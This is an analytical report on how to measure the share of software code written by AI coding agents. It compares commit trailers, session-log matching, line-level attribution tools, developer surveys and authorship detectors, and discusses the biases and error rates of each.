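*Agentic Much?*, the survey of 128,018 GitHub projects by Robbes and colleagues, searches most broadly. The researchers compiled 79 patterns for the names of authors and co-authors, 20 for branch names and four for pull request labels, covering 63 agents in all. They also compiled 93 patterns for files, because many developers keep instructions for an agent in a project file with a name such as CLAUDE.md.

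The researchers found agent files, or instructions telling Git to ignore such files, in 15,467 projects. Of the remaining 112,551 projects, 12,951 had marked commits. Adding the two groups gives 28,418 projects, or 22.2% of the total, that had adopted coding agents by February 21, 2026.

Robbes and colleagues' higher estimate of 28.66% allows for projects that used agents but left no visible trace. Of the projects with agent files, 61% also had marked commits. If the same share of adopters without agent files had marked commits, the 12,951 represent about 21,220 adopters (12,951 ÷ 0.61). They call this a very rough approximation because nobody can observe projects that leave no trace.

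Both percentages are shares of projects, and a project counts if it has at least one marked commit. The share of work is much smaller. In the median project with marked commits, 6.7% of the commits made since the project adopted agents were marked, though in a quarter of such projects more than 18.6% were.

Two of the researchers checked for false matches in about 400 each of the commits, files and pull requests that the patterns had picked out. They found eight clear mistakes among 397 commits (2%), one among 398 pull requests and none among the files. Another 5% of commits and 4% of files were borderline, such as small fixes from a tool that mainly reviews code. These rates are low, but the sample came from projects that had both agent files and marked commits, where a match is especially likely to be genuine. The researchers also checked only items that matched, so we can't tell from their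 results how much agent work the patterns missed.

Hora and Robbes did a similar check on their own search, and all 500 commits they inspected were correctly classified. The search covered 2,168 projects that had files for Claude Code, Cursor or Copilot, and it found 48,563 agent commits among more than 1.2 million, or about 4%. Only 1,219 of the projects had any marked commits. The other 44% had been set up for an agent but had no commits marked as an agent's work.

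More recent counts are higher. Horikawa and colleagues collected 2.8 million commits made to 1,226 established projects between June 2025 and August 2026, and found agent markers on about 170,000 of them, or 6%. In the subset they used to track changes over time, the share of commits with Claude Code's trailer rose from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. Every project in the collection had received at least one pull request from an agent, so the figures may be too high for GitHub as a whole, though they also leave out Codex.

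*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the patterns from Robbes and colleagues to pull requests that changed Java code and found agents in 115,771 of 336,041, or 34%. This is nearly six times the share that Horikawa and colleagues found, but most of the gap could come from differences in method. The Java study includes Codex and identifies agents by branch names and labels as well as accounts and trailers. It also classifies whole pull requests, so it could count a pull request as agent-supported if an agent signed only one of its four commits. A count of commits would record one agent commit and three others.

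### Marked commits inside an agent's pull request

A pull request from an agent can contain commits with no marker. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured how often this happens as part of a study of who repairs agents' code after a project accepts it. They classified every commit in 6,774 merged agent pull requests from AIDev, counting a commit as the agent's if the author's login or the commit message matched a known agent pattern.

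Fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carried any marker, so the researchers left Codex out of the results. For the other four agents, they calculated the share of commits in each pull request that carried a marker, then averaged those shares.

| Agent | Merged pull requests | Average share of commits marked | Pull requests with every commit marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,428 | 81.6% | 51.8% |
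| Devin | 1,813 | 80.1% | 56.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 72.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 130 | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| All four | 3,940 | 78.8% | 54.1% |

Some of the unmarked commits are probably people's corrections to the agent's work, and others are the agent's work without a signature, but the data don't show which are which. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as minimums, and they state that their classes measure who committed or marked a change, not who wrote it.

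Claude Code's figure may well be low because its users rewrite more of its code than Devin's users do. But it may also be low because Claude Code works under the developer's own account, so any commit without the trailer looks human. Devin's commits can be identified by its account name, whatever the message contains.

How Codex's commits are counted matters even more. Codex opened 2,834 of the pull requests, or 42%, and counting its unmarked commits as human would have cut the average agent share from 79% to roughly 46%. An organisation that uses several agents could make this mistake without noticing, because a search for trailers returns a plausible number even if one of the agents doesn't add them.

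### How markers go missing

The easiest way to remove a marker is to switch it off in the tool's settings. Robbes and colleagues found developers who went to more trouble than the settings require, for instance by writing long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its commits. One project had set up an automatic job to remove the labels that Codex put on pull requests.

Other developers lose the marker without meaning to. If Ruth lets an agent edit the files but reads the result and commits it herself, Git records an ordinary commit by Ruth. Robbes and colleagues suspect that a sizeable number of people work this way. Because these developers read the agent's work before committing it, the most closely checked work may be the least likely to carry a label.

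Squash merges can also remove markers, or change how often a marker appears over time. Copilot's agent often begins with a commit called "Initial plan", and this line survives when the combined message lists the original commits. Horikawa and colleagues found the line in 26.3% of Copilot's messages in February 2026 and 8.8% in April, after which the share recovered. They link the fall to a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch.

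A search can also miss markers that are present, as happened in AIDev's human sample. Ghaleb searched the text of its 6,618 pull requests and found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 (5.0%), including trailers that named a tool and links to agent sessions. He ignored "Co-authored-by" and "Signed-off-by" trailers that did not name an AI tool, because people routinely use these to credit one another. Including them would have roughly tripled the result.

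*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human sample to clean it. That total includes ordinary bots that had been counted as human, so it isn't an estimate of agents' work. The removals do suggest that "human" in such a dataset often means only that nobody found a marker.

Ghaleb's 5% covers agents whose use was disclosed somewhere. The evidence on agents that left no trace is indirect. Robbes and colleagues looked at 500 projects where the share of marked commits had dropped to zero. In half of them, someone had since added or updated an agent's instruction or configuration file. People seldom maintain instructions for a tool they no longer use, so many of these projects were probably still using agents without marking the commits. The researchers also noticed that projects about AI agents and language models were very likely to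 contain agent files but had only average or low shares of marked commits. They suspect that developers who know the tools well are more likely to turn the markers off.

It can be impossible to tell whether an agent wrote a particular change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent marker on any commit. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 people endorsed. The contributor said AI had provided only autocomplete. A marker count would record these commits as human, and nobody has established whether that is correct. Software that infers authorship from coding style can help identify commits to examine, but it makes too many mistakes to settle a dispute like this one.

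Labels that people must add by hand, such as the Linux kernel's former "Assisted-by" trailer, are missing whenever someone forgets or chooses not to add them.

### How markers end up on people's work

The VS Code fault put markers on code that people had written alone, but a marker can mislead even when the software works correctly. A person may assign Copilot to a pull request just to review the code, so *Testing with Coding Agents* ignored assignments. A search for "claude" in authors' names could also match a person called Claude, though Hora and Robbes found no such case in the 500 commits they checked.

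More often, an agent did take part but a person did much of the work. Suppose Owen writes 490 lines of a new invoicing feature in four commits, and an agent adds ten lines in a fifth, with its usual trailer. If Owen squashes the five commits into one and keeps the trailer, the main branch will contain a 500-line commit with an agent as co-author. Counting the lines in marked commits would then credit the agent with 50 times as many as it wrote. Robbes and colleagues had to label such commits AI-assisted as a whole, because comparing lines across so many projects would have taken too long.

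Their method for Codex can have the same effect. Codex doesn't sign its commits, so they identify its pull requests by branch name or label and attribute every commit by the pull request's author to Codex. If the developer finished the work by hand, the developer's commits count as Codex's too.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited these labels in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. One of the researchers read 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents and judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring trivial edits such as renaming a variable. Agents alone had made them in 67.1% of cases, agents and people had both contributed in 21.8%, and people alone had made them in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. None of the human cases came from Devin, as one might expect of an agent that works alone under its own account. Overall, about a quarter of the pull requests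 were partly or wholly human work, though the exact percentages are less certain because only one person did the labelling.

### When a marker count is a lower bound

Horikawa and colleagues recommend treating marker counts as a lower bound on agents' activity, and Robbes and colleagues also believe these counts are more likely to be too low than too high. This is usually right, but it depends on what the count is supposed to measure and how many changes carry markers.

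Suppose a search finds *M* marked changes and *U* unmarked ones. A fraction *f* of the marked changes should not have counted, and a fraction *m* of the unmarked ones should have. The true number is then:

true number = *M* × (1 − *f*) + *U* × *m*

The marker count *M* is a lower bound only if the number of changes it misses (*U* × *m*) is at least the number it wrongly includes (*M* × *f*).

The Java study has 115,771 marked pull requests and 215,388 unmarked ones that it classifies as human. The audit suggests that about 6.2% of the marked pull requests, or roughly 7,200, had no substantive contribution from an agent. The marked total is still a lower bound on the number with such a contribution if agents contributed substantively to at least 3.3% of the unmarked ones, which seems very likely given how easily markers disappear.

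Counting agent-authored pull requests is harder. Under a strict rule that excludes all mixed work, about 28% of the marked pull requests, or roughly 32,400, would not qualify. The number of marked pull requests would then remain a lower bound only if agents had written at least 15% of the unmarked ones on their own. They may have, but nobody has shown it. The 15% figure is only illustrative, because the audit and the Java study covered different projects and an agent may have written most of the code in some of the mixed pull requests.

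The lower-bound argument gets weaker as markers become more common. If 80 of every 100 changes carried a marker and 28% of those were partly or wholly human, the count would include about 22 changes that don't meet the strict rule. Only 20 changes would be unmarked, so the count would be too high even if agents had written all 20. At a company where nearly all changes carry an agent's trailer, that percentage therefore isn't a reliable minimum for the share that agents wrote.

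A marker count also stops being a lower bound on agents' work when the label covers other kinds of work. While VS Code's default was "all", its trailer covered autocomplete as well, so in a team that mostly used autocomplete, the count could exceed the number of agent commits even if it missed some of them.

### What a trailer doesn't record

A trailer applies to a whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the agent wrote or how many.

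"Co-authored-by: Copilot" doesn't identify the model either. Suppose the shop learns that one version of a model tended to write address checks with a security flaw. Ruth could use the trailer to list every commit that credits Copilot, but not to pick out the ones the faulty version wrote. She would have to guess from the dates, which might not help if her colleagues used different models in the same week.

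A trailer also stays the same when people later change the code. One study that Horikawa and colleagues cite found that 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had undergone further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to fit the project's conventions. If Owen rewrites half of an agent's function a month after the merge, the original commit still names the agent as co-author, and his own commit names only him. Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later modifications to agents' code, and this held for every way the study defined and counted modifications. The share of marked commits in a project's history can therefore stay the same while people replace the code that agents wrote.

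To count the agent's lines that reached the main branch, the shop would have to compare the merged code with a record of what the agent wrote during its session.

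## Matching agent session logs to merged code

A coding agent's session log contains the edits it made, even if nobody labelled the resulting commit. Commit labels can miss much of this work. In one project to write computer-checked mathematical proofs, agents produced all 2,778 commits, but *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that only 788 (28.4%) carried an agent's name or trailer. Anyone relying on these labels would have credited people with the other 1,990.

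An organisation can wait until someone merges a pull request and then search the session logs for the merged lines, as Anthropic's dashboard for Claude Code does. Alternatively, it can record who wrote each line at the moment of editing. Cursor does this for its own editor, and an open-source project called Git AI does it for many agents.

### How Claude Code's dashboard matches lines

After a merge, Anthropic's system works through roughly these steps:

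1. It extracts the lines that the pull request added.
2. It leaves out files that software usually generates, such as lists of exact library versions, build outputs and saved test data. It also leaves out any line longer than 1,000 characters.
3. It finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
4. It normalises the text by trimming spaces, making quotation marks uniform and converting everything to lowercase.
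5. It compares the pull request's lines with Claude's output and counts the matches, ignoring lines of three characters or fewer and lines that contain only brackets or similar punctuation.

If a developer has changed Claude's code by more than 20%, the system doesn't attribute it to Claude. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measures the difference, or whether it compares single lines or larger blocks.

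Normalising the text prevents routine formatting changes from breaking a match. If Claude writes `const Area = "SW1";` and the shop's formatting tool swaps the double quotation marks for single ones, the two versions still match. The method also works even if Ruth squashes the commits or deletes the trailer, because it compares the merged text.

### What a 100-line pull request scores

Suppose a pull request adds 130 lines, of which 20 are in a generated file and 10 contain only brackets. That leaves 100 countable lines. Claude Code wrote 80 of them, and Owen heavily rewrote 10 of those before the merge. Assuming the 20% rule applies line by line, Claude Code gets credit for 70 lines, or 70%.

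The whole pull request counts as "with Claude Code", and the system labels it "claude-code-assisted" on GitHub. It would get the same label if only one line had matched.

| How the 100 lines came about | Lines credited to Claude Code | Counts as "with Claude Code"? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code wrote 80, and Owen heavily rewrote 10 of those | 70 | Yes |
| Claude Code wrote 1, and Owen typed 99 | 1 | Yes |
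| Codex wrote all 100 | 0 | No |
| Claude Code wrote 80 in a session 30 days before the merge | 0 | No |

If the shop merged the first three of these in one week, the dashboard would show Claude Code in 67% of pull requests and 24% of lines (71 of 300). With Codex included, agents wrote 171 of the lines, or 57%. The 67% measures AI-assisted work at the lowest possible threshold, and the 24% is one product's share of lines.

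The last row means that slow reviews lower the score. The same 80 lines count if the shop merges them within three weeks but not if it takes a month, so a team that clears its review queue could see Claude's share rise without using Claude more.

### What the matching misses and what it may wrongly include

The matching covers only people who use Claude Code through their organisation's Team or Enterprise plan. It excludes API customers, who pay by usage through Anthropic's Console, and anyone who uses Claude through another company's integration. If Ruth uses the shop's Team plan and Owen uses an API key, Owen's pull requests would presumably still count toward the total, with all of his agent's work classed as human-written.

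It is also unavailable to organisations with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic doesn't keep their data. It doesn't cover code on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies host themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics*, subscribers to the individual Pro and Max plans get no usage analytics.

Organisations not covered by the matching can often still see how many lines their developers accepted from Claude Code. That number is a poor substitute for matching because, like Google's count of accepted characters, it includes code that someone later deletes. In *SWE-chat*, a dataset of almost 18,000 agent sessions, only 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into commits (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). People decided not to commit most of the rest.

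Anthropic's matched counts are probably too low overall, but matching text can also credit Claude with a line that a person typed. Suppose Claude writes `return false;` in the shop's address file, and Owen types the same line elsewhere in that file two weeks later. The documentation doesn't explain how the system would tell the two lines apart. The system also doesn't check which branch was used in a session, so code from an abandoned experiment might match.

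A shorter window reduces such coincidences. *RECAP* (2026), a platform for studying how people program with AI, matches edits from Copilot's chat to commits made within the next five minutes. A five-minute window may suit a classroom where software saves students' work automatically, but it would miss most of what a professional developer commits at the end of the day.

GitHub's audit log is not much help to an organisation that wants to match sessions to merged code itself. The log can identify the agent session behind an event, but *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that the log keeps Git events for only seven days.

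### Recording each line during editing

Cursor's editor records AI-written code when the user accepts it and tracks people's later edits in the same way, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *AI Code Tracking API's Core Data Mechanism*. The customer who received the reply then asked whether an AI-written line counts as human-written as soon as someone changes one character, but the thread ends without an answer.

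Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* gives organisations the number of lines in each commit that came from autocomplete, the number that came from the agent, and the number that were "non-AI". In the documentation's sample commit of 120 lines, autocomplete added 50, the agent added 40, and the remaining 30 were non-AI. Few published percentages separate the agent's share (33% here) from the total AI-assisted share (75%).

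Cursor's "non-AI" label is misleading because Cursor calculates that figure by subtracting its own tools' lines from the total. If Claude Code wrote the other 30 lines, Cursor would still label them non-AI. A team that uses both products could add the line counts from the two dashboards, but it might count a line twice if one agent wrote it and the other edited it.

Git AI is designed to avoid this problem by collecting records from many agents. It relies on hooks, which are commands that an agent's software runs automatically at set points. After the agent edits a file or runs a command, a hook identifies the new lines for Git AI, which saves them as a checkpoint marked as AI-written. Git AI marks any changes a person makes between the agent's runs as human. When the developer commits, it combines the checkpoints into a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without altering the commit.

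*Agent Trace*, the draft standard that Cursor proposed, defines only a format for such records, so each organisation has to choose software to create and store them. The table compares the fields in *Agent Trace* with those in the sample note from Git AI's *git-ai*.

| Information | Git AI's note | Agent Trace record |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the code | File and line ranges | File and line ranges, with an optional hash (a short code calculated from the text) |
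| Commit | The one the note is attached to | Optional |
| Who wrote the lines | An agent session | Human, AI, mixed or unknown |
| Tool and model | Both | Both optional |
| Person who ran the agent | Name and email address | No set field |
| Line counts | Added, deleted, accepted and overridden | No set field |
| Conversation | Link to the transcript | Optional link |

*Agent Trace* doesn't require records to include the commit, which is a serious weakness. Its line numbers refer to the file as it stood at a particular commit, so a record attributing lines 1 to 50 to an AI is hard to use without it. One of the draft's smaller faults is that its schema requires a version number with one dot, such as "1.0", but the example records all use "0.1.0" and would fail the check.

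### Rebasing, squashing and copying

Line records are easy to lose because Git gives a rebased or squashed commit a new identifier. Suppose a record shows that an agent wrote lines 10 to 25 of the address file in one of its four commits, and Ruth then squashes the four into one. If Owen later asks Git which commit last changed line 12, Git returns the new commit, which has no record unless software has copied it across.

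Git AI does this copying automatically. After a rebase, it carries the attribution over to the new commits, and after a squash, it merges the notes from the old commits into one. It also preserves attribution in cherry-picks, in which a developer copies a commit to another branch. Known gaps include renaming a file with `git mv`.

The copying has sometimes failed. In April, Git AI's *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry* (2026) announced a fix for rebases that dropped notes when developers resolved conflicts. Git AI's *Changelog* describes later cases in which squash merges lost notes or attributed code to the wrong author. In repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, colliding uploads can prevent some developers' notes from arriving, so Git AI now offers a separate database for notes.

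The Agent Trace draft leaves how to handle rebasing up to whoever implements it. But it does support Jujutsu, an alternative to Git that gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. Records that use those identifiers should keep pointing to the right change.

Copied code is harder for all of these methods to attribute. If Owen pastes an agent's function into a second file, Git AI would probably record the copy as his, since it treats edits between the agent's runs as human. Git AI had a form of copy detection until April, when its developers removed it because it left false gaps in the records. Agent Trace's optional hash can match an exact copy, but changing one character would produce a different hash. Anthropic's system would miss the copy unless Claude Code had also edited the second file within the time window.

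Recording edits as they happen also depends on every agent reporting them correctly. Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed the names or formats of their editing tools, and according to Git AI's changelog, each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. As with VS Code's trailer, the measured share of code written by agents could have fallen in those weeks even if nobody worked differently.

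### Who uses line-level records

Agent Trace has more supporters than confirmed users. Cognition, the company behind Devin, endorsed the draft in a January post, also titled *Agent Trace*, and listed Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules, Amp, OpenCode and Git AI as fellow supporters. In April, Thoughtworks put Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its guide to new technology and reported early interest from teams. At least one outside developer has built software for it, *agent-trace CLI*, which records edits by Cursor and Claude Code on the user's computer and can share them through Git notes. But the draft is still at version 0.1.0, and Kainan and Hershman wrote in *Agentic process evidence* (October 2026) that no standard for recording agents' work was widely adopted yet.

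Git AI is further along as working software. It supports twelve agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. Its developers say Anthropic's Claude Code team helped build the hooks for that agent. Git AI supports Agent Trace but stores its notes in its own format, so even projects that want a common standard don't yet share one.

The best public results come from another open-source tool, Entire.io, which saves session transcripts on a separate branch and links them to commits line by line. Baumann and colleagues collected its logs from more than 700 public projects whose developers chose to use it. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines, but few sessions were near that average. Agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions and none of it in 25%, where developers used them for tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. So a session log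 from the same afternoon as a commit doesn't show that the agent wrote any of the code unless someone compares the agent's lines with the committed ones.

The 55.3% applies only to work done in logged sessions, which can be a small part of a project. *Between the Commits* (2026) looked at 205 of the dataset's projects and found a median of eight logged sessions per project. Over the projects' whole histories, the median share of AI-authored commits was 0%. Much of that history may be older than the tool, and Entire.io's users are early adopters, so neither percentage is a good estimate for software in general.

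### Cost, privacy and later edits

| | Claude Code's dashboard | Cursor's tracking | Git AI | Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Team or Enterprise plan | Enterprise plan | Free software on every developer's computer, with a separate product for teams | Free format, but someone has to run software for it |
| Where the data goes | Anthropic, which also connects to the code on GitHub | Cursor's servers | The developer's computer, Git AI's cloud or the organisation's own store | Wherever the software puts it |
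| Agents covered | Claude Code | Cursor's own | Twelve | Any that create records |
| Lines a person edits before the merge | Not Claude's if more than 20% different | Tracked, by an unpublished rule | A person's changes count as human | Can be "mixed", with no threshold |

Anthropic's matching is the easiest to set up for an organisation that already has the right plan and keeps its code on github.com. An administrator connects the two accounts, and developers don't have to install anything else. But the matching only works if Anthropic has kept the session data, so organisations with the strictest privacy rules can't use it. They could use Git AI instead, which works offline and keeps transcripts out of the shared code.

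Records this detailed also make it easier to monitor staff. Anthropic's dashboard ranks the top ten contributors, and administrators can export every user's figures. Git AI's team product lets only the person who ran a session read its full transcript, but managers can see contributions and usage.

None of these methods has an obviously correct rule for edited lines. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a research tool that compares each block of code before and after a person edits it. If the two versions score above 0.75 on a standard measure of text similarity, the block still counts as the agent's. The researchers showed 24 people screenshots of five cases, and in four of them more than 83% agreed with the tool's classification. Some participants found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that an agent wrote and a person then changed, and some worried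 that companies would misuse the records to monitor developers. Most of the 24 had two years or less of professional experience, and none had used the tool.

Anthropic's method counts each merged pull request once, which is enough to calculate a monthly share. Git AI's notes stay attached to the lines of code after the merge, so the shop could still find the session behind a faulty address check a year later if it had kept the transcript.

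Signing a record makes later tampering visible, but as Kainan and Hershman point out, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true or complete. If a hook missed half of an agent's edits, the signed record would still pass the signature check.

### Whose product the numbers promote

These dashboards are partly sales material. Anthropic suggests using its metrics to "demonstrate ROI" (return on investment) and to decide whether Claude Code is worth paying for. In the post launching the metrics, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as more of them adopted the tool, but it didn't show how much of the increase Claude Code had caused.

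That purpose probably explains some of the counting rules. Labelling a pull request because of one matching line is reasonable if a customer wants to know how widely developers use the product, but much less so if the customer wants to know who wrote the code. A vendor also has little reason to count a competitor's work. But the 20% rule and the exclusion of trivial lines both lower Claude Code's score, so Anthropic hasn't simply picked the rules that make its product look best.

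Git AI also has a product to sell. Its *Claude's Analytics show you what AI costs* criticises Anthropic's metrics as heuristic and promises to show what AI "delivered". The criticism is fair about the matching, but Git AI is now part of OpenAI, whose Codex competes with Claude Code. Cursor, which proposed Agent Trace, belongs to SpaceX, according to NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub?* Both formats are open, so other developers could continue them, but companies that sell coding agents now own the main projects behind them.

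An organisation that uses several agents should therefore report a vendor's figure as the share for that vendor's product. It should list the remaining lines as unknown unless another record covers them.

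## Estimating the share from surveys and detectors

If nobody recorded who wrote a change, an organisation can ask its developers how much of their code came from AI, or run a detector, which is software that infers authorship from the finished work. Either method will produce a percentage for almost any team, but survey answers depend on people's memory and how the question is worded, and a detector can wrongly flag more human-written changes than the agent-written changes it correctly identifies.

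### What three developer surveys asked

DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, asks developers each quarter how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. It counts code as AI-authored if AI generated it and it was merged without major human rewrites. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* (2025) gave a figure of 22% across 266 companies. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) gave 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026 across more than 500 companies. In June, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 51.9% for the second quarter.

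The size of that jump is uncertain because DX's full July report, *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), gives different figures for the earlier quarters.

| Quarter | First published | July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 22% | 24% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% | 34% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 51.9% | 52% |

The second-quarter increase is 24.5 percentage points in the first column and 18 in the second. The July report's notes on method don't explain the revision, which could come from a different set of companies or a different way of averaging them.

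Sonar, which sells a tool for checking code, used a broader definition. In October 2025, it asked people what percentage of the code they committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools", and the average of 979 answers was 42% (*State of Code Developer Survey report*, 2026). On its website, Sonar shortens this to AI accounting for 42% of committed code, which leaves out "assisted".

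JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 to divide the previous month's work code into three types. On average, developers reported that agents fully generated about 47%, and that they themselves wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% with no AI. Of the three companies, only JetBrains asked about agents separately from other AI tools.

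JetBrains' percentages add up to 112%, mainly because respondents chose ranges such as 61–80% and JetBrains used the middle of each range. JetBrains would record a developer's true split of 65%, 25% and 10% as 70.5%, 30.5% and 10.5%, which totals 111.5%. It also kept some answers that could not add up to 100%, removing only those whose lowest possible total was above 150% or whose highest was below 80%. Scaling the three averages to total 100% would reduce the agents' share from 47% to about 42%. Sonar's figure is also 42%, but the match is a coincidence because Sonar's figure includes assisted code and is more than half a year older.

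Suppose Owen merges 1,000 lines in a month and knows exactly where each came from. He would still give the three companies different percentages.

| Owen's lines | DX: "AI-authored" | JetBrains: "fully generated by AI agents" | Sonar: "generated or significantly assisted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 that an agent wrote and he left alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 that he pasted from a chat assistant | Yes | No | Yes |
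| 300 that AI drafted and he largely rewrote | No | No | Yes |
| 200 that he wrote alone | No | No | No |
| Share | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Other surveys define the share differently. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a research programme on software teams, includes a question about what percentage of a team's work is "supported by AI". Owen could reasonably answer 100% if he asks a chat assistant about every change. EconoTimes reports that New Relic, another software company, surveyed 200 US technology managers about code that AI "generated or significantly refactored". The managers were estimating other people's work, and 67% of them said such code made up between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly output.

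### Which way respondents may err

DX expects errors in both directions. Developers may forget work that an agent completed without them, and they may exaggerate if they think managers judge them on their use of AI. DX lists company mandates among the causes of the second-quarter increase, but mandates give people a reason to report more AI use as well as to use it more.

DX also suspects that respondents think about how often they hand work to AI rather than how much code it produces, so it interprets its percentages as the share of coding work people delegate. In the online shop's example month, agents' share was 40% by hours but 75% by lines, so a developer who answers based on effort could give a much lower figure than a line count.

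One result from late 2025 suggests that survey answers are quite rough. People who used AI daily said it wrote 24% of their merged code, and people who used it monthly said just over 20%. The true shares seem unlikely to be that close, even though some monthly users may generate a lot of code in one sitting.

Memory is a bigger problem for Sonar's trend line, which rises from 6% in 2023 to 19% in 2024 and 42% in 2025, with forecasts of 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027. All five numbers come from the same survey in October 2025, so the 2023 figure is based on what people remembered about their work two years earlier.

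Survey estimates also depend on who responds. Everyone in Sonar's survey had used AI at work within the past year. If one developer in ten used no AI and the rest averaged 42%, the average for all developers would be about 38%. DX's customers have chosen to pay for productivity measurement, and DX acknowledges that they may not represent other companies. JetBrains adjusted its sample to resemble the world's developers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products.

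All three companies average people's percentages without weighting them by how much code each person produces. Suppose one developer merges 9,000 lines in a month, 90% of them from agents, and another merges 1,000, 10% of them from agents. Their average answer is 50%, but agents wrote 82% of the lines. If heavy users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, as seems likely, surveys will understate the share of lines written by agents.

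Developers also use agents unevenly, which an average doesn't show. About 22% of JetBrains' respondents got more than 80% of their code from agents. The share was 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea but around 16% in Europe and the UK, so an international company could get quite different results from two of its offices.

Sonar, DX and JetBrains all sell tools to developers, so they have an interest in some of the results. Sonar sells a code checker, and its survey found a lot of AI-written code and little trust in it, which supports the case for buying one. Its website also says that its customers have fewer outages caused by AI-written code. DX publishes survey estimates but sells a more exact alternative, described in *Introducing AI Code Insights*, that runs on developers' machines and matches agents' edits to commits. JetBrains' tools include AI features. These interests don't make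 the numbers wrong, and DX and JetBrains are fairly open about the weaknesses of their methods.

The rise in the first half of 2026 was probably real. JetBrains surveyed a different group of developers at about the same time as DX and also got a figure near 50%, with a narrower definition. DX's automatic records show that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, which is what one would expect if agents were writing more of the code. (DX's title calls this nearly double, but it is an increase of 64%.)

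### Detecting commits after removing the markers

A detector doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it has to be trained and tested on examples whose authorship is known. Horikawa and colleagues used agent markers to identify such examples. They took 7,837,946 commits from the same projects in which they had counted markers, some from before AI assistants existed and some from after agents became available. They then removed the trailers, tool names and other giveaways, trained detectors on some of the projects and tested them on the others.

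Each detector gives every commit a score. One common way to judge the scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best detector in the main test, which used the words in the commit message and the code, reached 0.859.

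To label individual commits, researchers must also choose a score above which the detector flags a commit. At the threshold Horikawa and colleagues selected, the best detector flagged about half of the agents' commits (a recall of 0.497), and only about a third of the commits it flagged were labeled as agents' work (a precision of 0.332).

Precision is low because agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. For every 10,000 commits, the results are roughly as follows.

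| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| All commits | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6.3% of human commits, but human commits outnumber agents' commits 16 to 1. If agents had made half of the commits and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 89%. Horikawa and colleagues saw a similar effect in their data. As Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, the precision of an unchanged detector rose from 2.8% to 32.0%, although the detector got no better at ranking commits.

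The opposite problem arises when agents do nearly all the work. If they made 90% of the commits, almost every flagged commit would be an agent's, but humans would have made only about 17% of the unflagged ones. A company that used the detector to find its remaining human-written code would find mostly agents' code.

### What the detectors recognise

Detectors rely mostly on how agents describe their changes. In a typical project, Claude Code's median commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human one. A detector given only the messages reached an AUC of 0.859, while one given only the code reached 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project, month and language, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

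A detector like this will miss a developer who lets an agent edit the files and then writes a short commit message by hand. It may also flag someone who writes unusually thorough messages.

Horikawa and colleagues also tested gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without training it for the task. On a sample of 4,000 commits, half from agents, it reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 examples, about the same as the trained detectors they compared it with. If the sample had contained agents' commits at their real share, the model's precision would have been 0.143.

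Detectors did worse on agents that were missing from their training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based detector's AUC on Claude Code's commits fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing. A second detector, which used measurements such as message length, reached 0.702, but at the threshold chosen for the other agents it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Its AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Jules were much higher, at about 0.9, though Devin and Jules had only a few hundred commits between them.

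Poor results on unfamiliar agents matter because detectors are most useful where markers are missing. The study leaves out Codex, so its results don't show how many of Codex's commits a detector would find.

Performance also changed over time. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot the next month, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August. The decline to 0.61 coincided with a drop in "Initial plan" lines and other standard text in Copilot's messages.

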